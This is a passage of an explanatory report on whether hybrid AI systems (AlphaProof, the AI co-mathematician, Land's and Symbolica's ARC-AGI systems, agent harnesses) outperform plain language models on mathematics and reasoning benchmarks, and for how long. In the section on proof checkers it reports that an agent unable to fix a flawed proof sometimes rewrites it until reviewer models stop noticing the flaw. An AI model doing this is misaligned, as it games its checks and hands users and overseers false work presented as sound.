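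AlphaProof used the same loop during the Olympiad. When it could not solve a contest problem, it generated variations of the problem, proved these, and learned from them until it found a full solution.

### The Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

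The systems worked under much easier conditions than students do. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours each. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the proofs by the IMO's rules.

A year later, Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini Deep Think that read the official problems and answered in ordinary prose, with no formal checker. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it scored 35 points within the contest's time limit. IMO coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students' but did not inspect the system.

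| Year | System | Score | Time | Human translation | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Up to three days for a problem | Yes | Two mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Contest limit | No | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Contest limit | No | Former medallists |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Set limit | Human help barred | IMO organisers, reportedly |
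| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Set limit | Human help barred | IMO organisers, reportedly |

OpenAI's 2025 International Math Olympiad (IMO) score is less well verified than Google's. According to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI ran its own test on the published problems instead of entering the contest, so the IMO could not verify the result. Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores* reports that former medallists checked the answers.

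The formal hybrid's lead over prose models therefore lasted about a year, if problems from different years are similar enough to compare. Its lead over publicly available models lasted longer. *MathArena* (2025), an independent evaluation that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that the models it tested scored below 40 per cent on the 2025 problems, or less than 17 points. The hybrid had scored 28 points on the 2024 problems.

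Gemini's result also came from a combination of methods. Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers, which is a form of search. DeepMind also gave it a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems, and trained it by reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data. But it did not use AlphaProof's two defining components, the formal language and the checker. Google has not published how much computation either result required, and four and a half hours on many processors could involve more computation than three days on a few.

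In July 2026 two Chinese companies claimed perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, the lightest of its three new models, had solved all six problems. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported that Huawei claimed the same for its system, Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading, and Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the organisers graded both companies' entries. These reports do not state whether either system used a formal checker, so the results are poor evidence for or against combining techniques.

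Other perfect scores from 2026 are less certain. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, tested four more systems and gave each 42 points. According to Jurnalul, agents built on Anthropic's Claude did the marking. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, which reports the software company Cline's own test, also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 42 points, but gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 only 35, compared with 42 from Das. That 7-point gap is worth one full problem, so scores can evidently depend on who runs and marks the test.

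Cline's test suggests that this ability has become cheap. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points for about 12 cents, two more than DeepMind's hybrid scored in 2024 on a different set of problems. Even if Cline's marking was a few points too generous, a small model now comes close to a score that in 2024 took specialised systems, human translators and days of computation.

The best scores rose from 28 to 35 to 42, but they are a poor measure of the rate of progress. Each increase is worth one problem, the difficulty varies from year to year, and 42 is the maximum score.

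### FrontierMath and the AI co-mathematician

FrontierMath's Tier 4, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, tests harder mathematics. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote its problems as short research projects. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5 per cent when the tier opened in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

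Between those dates, a hybrid briefly held the record. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a coordinating agent splits a project among several other agents. Some search the literature, some write and run programs, some attempt proofs, and reviewers send flawed work back. All of them use ordinary language models not specially trained for the task.

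The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, scored 19 per cent on its own, or about 9 problems. Epoch entered the problems itself, and the developers could not see them or watch the system work.

Some of the solutions show where the additional ability came from. On a problem about tilings from DeepMind's internal test, the co-mathematician converted the core of the question into a logic puzzle that standard software could solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was much harder. On another problem, about representation theory, the co-mathematician found the exact statement of a published theorem, while the models alone tried to apply more general theorems whose conditions the problem did not quite meet.

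However, the comparison does not control for computation. Models usually take FrontierMath in Epoch's standard harness, which has a Python interpreter and a hard token limit. The co-mathematician had 48 hours per problem, its own tools and no token limit. Letting Gemini try each problem repeatedly would probably have produced some of the 29-point gain. The comparison with Deep Think partly tests this explanation, because Deep Think already explores several solutions at once. A single call to it did worse than the co-mathematician on the internal problems, but also used less computation.

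| System | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best system at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 19% |
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | Original | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports the scores for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both models ran in Epoch's standard harness, so they beat the co-mathematician's score without its teams of agents. The hybrid's lead appears to have lasted only weeks.

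But Epoch changed the test between the two scores. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) left 43 problems, after a review that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors and every error made the official answer wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 58 per cent on the original set. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how misleading a direct comparison between 48 and 75 per cent could be. Running the co-mathematician on the corrected problems would show how far the newer models surpassed it.

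Better models clearly produced most of the rise since then. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent in early 2026, and within months a new model scored 88 per cent in the same standard harness. Corrections to the problems could not plausibly explain a change that large. The co-mathematician's gain over Gemini was substantial but smaller than the improvement from one generation of models to the next.

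Astra's score on the tier may reflect more than one method. If it ran in the usual way, it had a Python interpreter, which can test thousands of cases or do algebra that would be slow and unreliable in prose. It may also have explored many lines of reasoning before it answered. Measuring each contribution would require runs with and without Python, and with different limits on thinking. Without those runs, 97.6 per cent is the score of a model plus at least some tools and search, even though Astra needed much less surrounding software than the co-mathematician did.

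A team could also rebuild the co-mathematician around a newer model, since its design does not depend on Gemini. But a test like Tier 4 could hardly measure the benefit, because a base model that scores 97.6 per cent leaves a hybrid only 2.4 points to gain.

### AlphaEvolve and repeated sampling

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to search for programs instead of proofs. It suits problems where finding a good answer is hard but scoring one is easy. One such problem is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap, making the sum of their radii as large as possible.

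The loop starts with a simple program. A language model reads it, along with some earlier attempts, and writes a modified version. An automatic evaluator runs the new program and scores its answer. The system stores the result and chooses which programs to show the model next, favouring those that score well or differ from the rest. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, it returns the best program it has found.

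Systems of this kind have many adjustable parts, including several language models and elaborate rules for choosing programs. An ablation can show whether the full system needs each part, but not whether a much simpler system would do as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested the latter on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems.

Gideoni and colleagues' simplest baseline generates many independent programs with a language model and keeps the best. A slightly more complex one generates a batch, then prompts the model with a random selection of the programs that ran successfully to produce another batch. Neither favours high-scoring programs during the search. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they compared these baselines with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per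 problem.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in batches did so on six. The table shows four of the results beside AlphaEvolve's published ones. Higher values are better except for the uncertainty inequality.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
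| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The kissing number is how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve's large lead on this problem suggests that evolution helps when a good answer builds on earlier constructions, because language models tend to start from scratch. However, AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, which may explain its lead instead. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is fairer, but Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a second run might have changed several results.

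The researchers found that human choices about the problem mattered more than the search method. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound for the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method they tested reached the same value. When they rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times larger than AlphaEvolve's. Prompts also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in one of three with a plain prompt.

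*The Little Scientist* (2026) offers some support from a prediction task outside mathematics. Three open-source systems of this type achieved nearly the same accuracy, between 0.852 and 0.862 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding various layers of agents to one of them gave scores from 0.830 to 0.865, so the additions could lower accuracy as easily as raise it. The study's highest score was the best of many attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

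These findings are evidence against elaborate search more than against hybrid systems. Even independent sampling needs an evaluator to pick the best program, and a language model alone could not reliably tell a record-breaking packing from an invalid one. Pairing a model with an automatic test seems to provide most of the benefit, with additional components adding much less.

### Why proof checkers are still useful

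A high score on FrontierMath shows that a model reaches correct final answers, not that its reasoning is sound. Correct final answers are enough for a test with a known answer, but a mathematician working on an open problem has no answer to compare with and needs a correct proof.

Language models can review each other's proofs, but Zheng and colleagues found that an agent that cannot repair a flawed argument sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. If each flawed version had a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass in 20 revisions would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. More revisions therefore make the system more likely to deliver a false proof, and people also find such proofs hard to spot. In other cases the agents and reviewers never agree, and their reasoning gets worse with each round.

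Repeated attempts do not make a formal checker more likely to accept an invalid proof. If the 20 versions are all invalid, Lean rejects them all. Every proof in the current co-mathematician is informal, and Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a prover such as AlphaProof to increase confidence in the results. The purpose of this hybrid would be reliability, and a benchmark that marks only final answers would show little of the benefit.

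Checking also limits how quickly people can use the models' proofs. An AI system can write a 20-page proof in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it. Stronger models widen this gap because their proofs are more plausible and their remaining mistakes are harder to find. A formal checker therefore becomes more useful to mathematicians as the model improves, even if it no longer raises the model's score.

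Lean can help only where its libraries already contain the necessary definitions, which they lack for much current research. Nature Asia reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledge that it has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems. A formal proof also guarantees only the statement as written in Lean. If the translation leaves out a condition or defines a term slightly wrongly, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A mathematician therefore still has to read the statement, though not every line of the proof.

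## The ARC-AGI puzzles: how long combined systems stayed ahead

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath just as newer models were overtaking the AI co-mathematician, so it is unclear how long that system stayed ahead. The dates are clearer for the ARC-AGI puzzles. Outside teams build systems on top of released models, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, scores both the systems and the models alone on the same unpublished puzzles.

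Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which one hidden rule turns every input grid into its output grid. The solver must work out the rule, apply it to a new input and get every cell right within two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for it, and that solving one takes only basic ideas such as objects and counting. In one puzzle, the examples show water flowing down the grid, but the test grid adds walls that block the flow, so a program can reproduce every example and still get the test wrong.

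### Writing a program or predicting the grid

Researchers attacked the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in two ways. In induction, a model writes a program that reproduces the examples, then runs it on the test grid. In transduction, a model predicts the output grid directly. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained one language model for each approach, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter network, and joined them:

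1. The induction model writes up to 20,000 Python programs.
2. A computer runs each program on the examples and keeps those that reproduce every output.
3. If any programs are left, the system takes its answer from them.
4. If none are left, it uses the transduction model's prediction.

The system tries induction first because it can check a program against the examples, which it can't do with a direct prediction. About 9 per cent of the programs that fitted the examples still got the test grid wrong.

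| | Early version | Full version | Reduced version, public puzzles | Reduced version, private puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 11.1% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 4% |
| Transduction | 13.5% | 43.0% | 32.3% | 18% |
| Both | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.5% | 19% |

In the early version, the separate scores add up to 24.6 per cent and the pair solved 19.5 per cent, so the puzzles that both models solved can make up at most about 5 per cent of the total. Most puzzles that one model solved were therefore missed by the other. To check whether this was luck, Li and colleagues trained many models from different random starting points. Models of the same type tended to solve the same puzzles, but models of different types did not. For example, programs were better at counting, and direct prediction was better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal or more vertical.

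The full version gained 13.8 points over transduction alone. Since a system with neither model would score zero, the interaction is 56.8 − 38.0 − 43.0 + 0 = −24.2, so the two models' gains overlapped considerably. The error rates also show this overlap. Induction left 62 per cent of puzzles unsolved and transduction left 57 per cent. If their failures were independent, the two together would have left 35 per cent unsolved, but they left 43 per cent.

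The combination also needed enough computation. To fit the limits of a public contest, Li and colleagues cut the search to a few hundred programs and stopped training the transduction model on each puzzle's own examples. This reduced system beat transduction alone by one point on the private puzzles.

With more computation, combining the two approaches still helped after one of them improved. A rival team with a better way of training on each puzzle scored 47.1 per cent without Li and colleagues' models and 61.9 per cent with them. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best entries using only one approach scored around 40 per cent, and that all the leaders used both. That year's contest winners, the ARChitects, scored 53.5 per cent. According to ARC Prize, the entrepreneur Jeremy Berman reached 53.6 per cent with a system in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs, tested them and wrote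 variations on the best ones. Sonnet alone scored 14 per cent.

These leads were short. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that, shortly after the 2024 contest, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88 per cent at $20,000. The higher score may not come from a single method, because the hundredfold increase in spending probably paid for many attempts at each puzzle.

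### ARC-AGI-2 from 3 to 96 per cent

ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles. At least two human testers solved each one, but the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average tester solved at most 53 per cent of them.

The test puzzles come in three sets of 120. Anyone can see the public set. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private set, but sends it to AI companies' servers for testing. The private set is for contest entries.

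In the table of main results, "plain" means a released model without an outside team's software, the nearest thing here to a single-method system. Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) gives most of the scores up to early February 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives those from June onwards. The public-set scores come from Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026). The least certain entries are the second Deep Think score and GPT-5.4 Pro's, which IntuitionLabs lists without stating the test set.

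| Reported | System | Class | Score | Cost per puzzle | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | Plain | 3.0% | – | Semi-private |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Uncertain | 45.1% | $77.16 | Semi-private |
| 20 November 2025 | Poetiq's system | Combined | 54.0% | $30.57 | Semi-private |
| 5 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Plain | 37.6% | $2.20 | Semi-private |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Plain | 52.9% | $1.90 | Semi-private |
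| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Uncertain | 54.2% | $15.72 | Semi-private |
| 3 February 2026 | Land's system | Combined | 72.9% | $38.99 | Semi-private |
| 10 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | 79.0% | $3.81 | Public |
| 10 February 2026 | Symbolica's system | Combined | 85.3% | $6.94 | Public |
| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Uncertain | 84.6% | – | Not stated |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Uncertain | 83.3% | – | Not stated |
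| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Plain | 89.2% | – | Semi-private |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Plain | 92.5% | – | Semi-private |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | Plain | 95.0% | – | Semi-private |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Plain | 95.8% | – | Semi-private |

TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq, a small AI company, announced its result on 20 November. ARC Prize had verified it by 5 December. Poetiq's software puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro into a refinement loop, in which the model proposes a solution and revises it after getting feedback. This raised Gemini's score from 31 to 54 per cent, at 38 times the cost.

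It is uncertain whether Deep Think counts as a combined system, because it may run several lines of reasoning and combine them, as Google's Olympiad version did in 2025. It certainly reasons at length, using 138,000 reasoning tokens on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96. ARC Prize (2025) expected model companies to build general refinement methods into their products, where users would not see them. If Deep Think is an example, one combined system overtook another in February 2026. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's Pro models, since GPT-5.2 Pro cost about eight times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2.

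### How Land's system worked

Johan Land, an independent researcher, built his system from three models. On the semi-private puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent alone, Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 31. Land also reports 54.0 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro alone, but his own table lists that as the score with Poetiq's refinement. GPT-5.2 is therefore the fair baseline, as the strongest single model, and the combination gained 20 points over it.

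For each test grid, the system makes up to 29 attempts. Eight work from the grids as text, ten from a picture of them, and eleven by writing code. The system slightly distorts the pictures because exact ones gave worse results, possibly because they led the models to reason cell by cell. If the early attempts mostly agree, the system skips the rest. In Land's own run on the public set, it stopped after eight attempts on 37 of the 167 test grids and got 36 of those right.

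Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads the reasoning behind all the attempts in one long prompt and picks two answer grids, giving two points to its first choice and one to its second. A judge may also write an answer that none of the attempts contains. The two grids with the most points become the system's two guesses.

Land used judges because the most common answer is often wrong on hard puzzles. In one case, twelve attempts agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another, and a single attempt was right. The judges found that the attempts differed mainly in how they treated the edge of the grid, and used the two guesses to cover both possibilities.

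His figures from the public run show how much each stage contributed:

| How the system chooses its two guesses | Grids solved, out of 167 |
|---|---|
| The two most common answers | 120 |
| Judges choose among the attempts | 127 |
| Judges may also compose an answer | 128 |
| A perfect judge of the same attempts | 144 |

Judging added 8 correct grids, or nearly 5 percentage points; a simple vote would have scored about 72 per cent. Symbolica reports that GPT-5.2 alone scored 59.8 per cent on 107 of the 120 public puzzles, so making many varied attempts and counting votes probably produced more of the gain than judging did.

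Some of that could come from extra computation. Land's public run cost $19.69 per puzzle, about ten times as much as GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 Pro cost $15.72 per puzzle and scored only 1.3 points more than GPT-5.2, while Land's system scored about 20 points more. Spending the money on different kinds of attempt evidently worked better than spending it on OpenAI's more expensive version, but 29 ordinary GPT-5.2 attempts might have done nearly as well. Land did not test that because each full run cost about $2,400.

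The different forms of input did help on some grids. Of the 130 grids for which the system made all 29 attempts, 2 were solved only by text attempts, 6 only by picture attempts and 7 only by code attempts. A puzzle that involved magnifying a small region suited pictures, and one that involved following the edges of shapes suited code.

Adding structure could also make results worse. Land tried a pipeline that identified the objects, then the change, and then solved the puzzle. The handovers between steps caused confusion and made the answers less varied. IBM's Watson team had a similar experience with the rigid pipeline it abandoned in 2007.

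### How long the leads lasted

| Combined system | First match | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Poetiq, 20 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (class uncertain), by mid-December | Less than a month |
| Poetiq, 20 November 2025 | Opus 4.6, by 10 February | At most 12 weeks |
| Land, 3 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 on the public set, by 10 February | At most a week |
| Land, 3 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (class uncertain), 12 February | 9 days |
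| Land, 3 February 2026 | Claude Fable 5 on the semi-private set, 9 June | At most 18 weeks |

Land's lead over plain models therefore lasted between a few days and about four months. The short estimate comes from the public set, where Opus 4.6 scored 79.0 per cent and Land's system scored 76.1. IntuitionLabs lists scores from 69 to 75 per cent for other tests of Opus 4.6, some below and some above the 72.9 per cent that Land's system scored on the semi-private set.

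Counting from 3 February, when ARC Prize published the result, also makes the lead look short. Land had submitted the system seven weeks earlier, on 15 December, and counting from then makes the public-set lead about eight weeks. The official test conditions probably lowered his score and raised his costs. OpenAI's private mode did not let the models run and debug code, and frequent server errors forced the system to repeat many requests.

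Plain models' scores rose from 3.0 to 92.5 per cent in the 14 months to July 2026, or more than 6 points a month. At that rate, plain models would close a 20-point gap in about three months. By September, DeepSeek's lightweight V4.1 Flash scored 72.9 per cent, the same as Land's result.

Cheap combined systems did not stay ahead either. Chollet and colleagues report that the team NVARC won the November 2025 contest with a score of 24.0 per cent on the private puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. Its system combined a language model that trains on each puzzle's examples with components based on a tiny network that repeatedly revises its answer. By early February, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was scoring 33.6 per cent on the semi-private set at $0.23 per puzzle. The comparison is close to cost-matched, though the puzzle sets and cost accounting differ.

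Plain models' scores may have risen partly because the models were trained on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC material. Combined systems get the same advantage from the models they contain, so it affects the measured pace of progress more than the comparison between the two kinds of system.

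### One harness on three models

Symbolica's tests show what happens when a team rebuilds a combined system around a better model. The company's 350-line program gives a model a Python workspace in which it can write code, test it on the examples and hand parts of the puzzle to copies of itself. These are the company's own figures for the public set:

| Model | Alone | In the harness | Points gained | Errors removed | Cost per puzzle, alone and in the harness |
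|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | 49.6% | 21.4 | 30% | $1.37, $10.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 70.3% | 10.5 | 26% | $2.05, $5.03 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 85.3% | 6.3 | 30% | $3.81, $6.94 |

The harness added fewer points as the models improved, and Land had predicted that the gap between combined systems and their best component would narrow. But the harness removed about the same share of the remaining errors each time. Poetiq's loop had removed a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors. So the technique remained useful when a better model arrived, although the bitter lesson might suggest otherwise, and it added fewer points because there were fewer errors left to correct. On a model that already scores 92.5 per cent, removing 30 per cent of the errors would add only 2.3 points.

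The near-match between the two Opus models is partly luck. Opus 4.5 on its own was limited to 32,000 reasoning tokens, but the version in the harness was not, so some of the harness version's 21-point gain may come from longer reasoning. The score for GPT-5.2 on its own leaves out 13 puzzles.

These results fit a level effect. The best combined system led the best plain model by 16 points on 5 December and by 20 on 3 February. A week later, the lead was 6 points on the public set. A rate effect would require the lead to widen over time, and it shows no sign of doing so.

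Later combined systems may still be ahead. IntuitionLabs lists scores of 95.1 per cent for the company Imbue and 97.9 per cent for Confluence Lab, and Confluence Lab's score would beat every plain model up to November 2026. But IntuitionLabs does not state which puzzles the two systems solved. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the foundation verifies community entries only on the semi-private sets of the first two versions, and teams report all other scores themselves, using public puzzles.

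### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions. Players must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends partly on how few actions they take compared with people. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent.

Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, which differ in what the model can remember between turns. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

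| Reasoning effort | Standard: score, total cost | Provider Adapter: score, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the harness accounts for 35.9 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

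Extra computation cannot explain the gain. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning does not have to work out the rules again.

The table also gives the four scores needed to test for an interaction between the adapter and maximum effort:

Interaction = 98.6 − 62.7 − 96.7 + 35.2 = −25.6

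Maximum effort and the adapter worked slightly better together than their separate effects would predict. The overlap looks large because the adapter alone left only 5 per cent of the errors, or 3.3 points. Maximum effort alone left 58 per cent of the errors, so adding it to the adapter should have cut those 3.3 points to 1.9, but it cut them to 1.4.

It is debatable whether the adapter makes Astra a more combined system, since it adds no separate solver and mostly lets the model use memory that the Standard harness takes away. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the puzzles, treats the two cases differently, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting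 general settings that any customer can use.

A third harness, PRO-LONG, is a clearer example of combining techniques. It let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own map readers, search programs and planners for each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

ARC Prize concludes that its two main harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize will publish both scores. It does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

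Measured progress depends on the choice of harness. In the Standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7 per cent with Astra in September, a gain of about 55 points from a better model. Many reports instead compared 7.8 with 99.9, a score from a different harness, and so combined the effects of the harness and the model.

Readers could make the same mistake with ARC Prize's list of results, which shows 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 99.95 for GPT-6. On that list, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46 per cent on 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 scored 100 on 17 November. The list does not give the harness used for each score, so readers cannot tell from these results how much of the remaining gain came from the models themselves.

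## Language-model agents, their harnesses and multi-agent teams

The two harnesses that ARC Prize used on GPT-6 Astra differed mainly in what the model could remember. Most harnesses do much more than manage memory, letting a language model repair software, search company filings or reproduce a scientific result. Researchers have begun to vary the model and the harness separately to see how much each contributes.

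### The loop

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of the loop like this:

action = π(history)

observation = E(action)

new history = history + (action, observation)

π is the model's way of choosing an action and E is the environment it acts on. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that sorts dates wrongly. The history starts with that request. The model reads it and writes a command to search the files for the word "date". The harness runs the search and adds the list of matching files to the history. The model reads the longer history, opens a file, edits it and runs the tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the history and the model tries again. If the history grows too long for the model to read, the harness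 has to cut part of it.

The model only writes text, and the harness supplies everything else. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents a general-purpose harness with web search, a Python interpreter, a command line, a file editor and a second model that can describe pictures. It makes the agent plan every four steps and stops it after 200 steps. Specialised harnesses are built for one kind of work. For example, SWE-Agent has its own commands for editing code, and CORE-Agent has prompts about reproducing the results of published papers.

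Every agent is therefore a hybrid system. A model with no tools can't open a file, so most agent tasks have no single-method baseline.

### Measuring a technique in training computation

In 2023 researchers had dozens of ways to improve a finished model, each tested on different problems. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put them on one scale using the compute-equivalent gain, the measure that Gundlach and colleagues later applied to model designs. For a technique added after training, it takes four steps:

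1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Measure the same model's score with the technique added.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions in the style of Monte Carlo tree search. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train either model, but common estimates are 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. On those estimates, the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation.

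LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem when it ran, because it tried five continuations at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each one (5 × 8 × 2 = 80).

On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS's improvement over a simpler agent was equivalent to using about 400 times the training computation. GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 on that test, so they assumed that every 15 points was equivalent to ten times the training computation. LATS scored 39 points more than the simpler agent, and 10^(39/15) is about 400. But the assumption is based on two models, and if GPT-4 had led by 20 points, the same calculation would have given 89. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain.

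The method's main weakness is that it relies on single benchmarks. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. But Toolformer was no better at translation, even though it also had a translation tool. Its gain, measured in equivalent training computation, is therefore more than 20-fold on the fact and arithmetic tests and about 1, meaning no improvement, on translation.

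A large gain can also mean that more training hardly helps on the chosen test. Davidson and colleagues estimated the combined gain from better training data and majority voting on Minerva, a model for mathematics and science, at 6 on school arithmetic and 1.2 million on contest problems. They considered some of these figures implausibly high. Inventors of a technique also have a reason to pick tests that make it look good. If no model can do the task without a harness, C′ doesn't exist.

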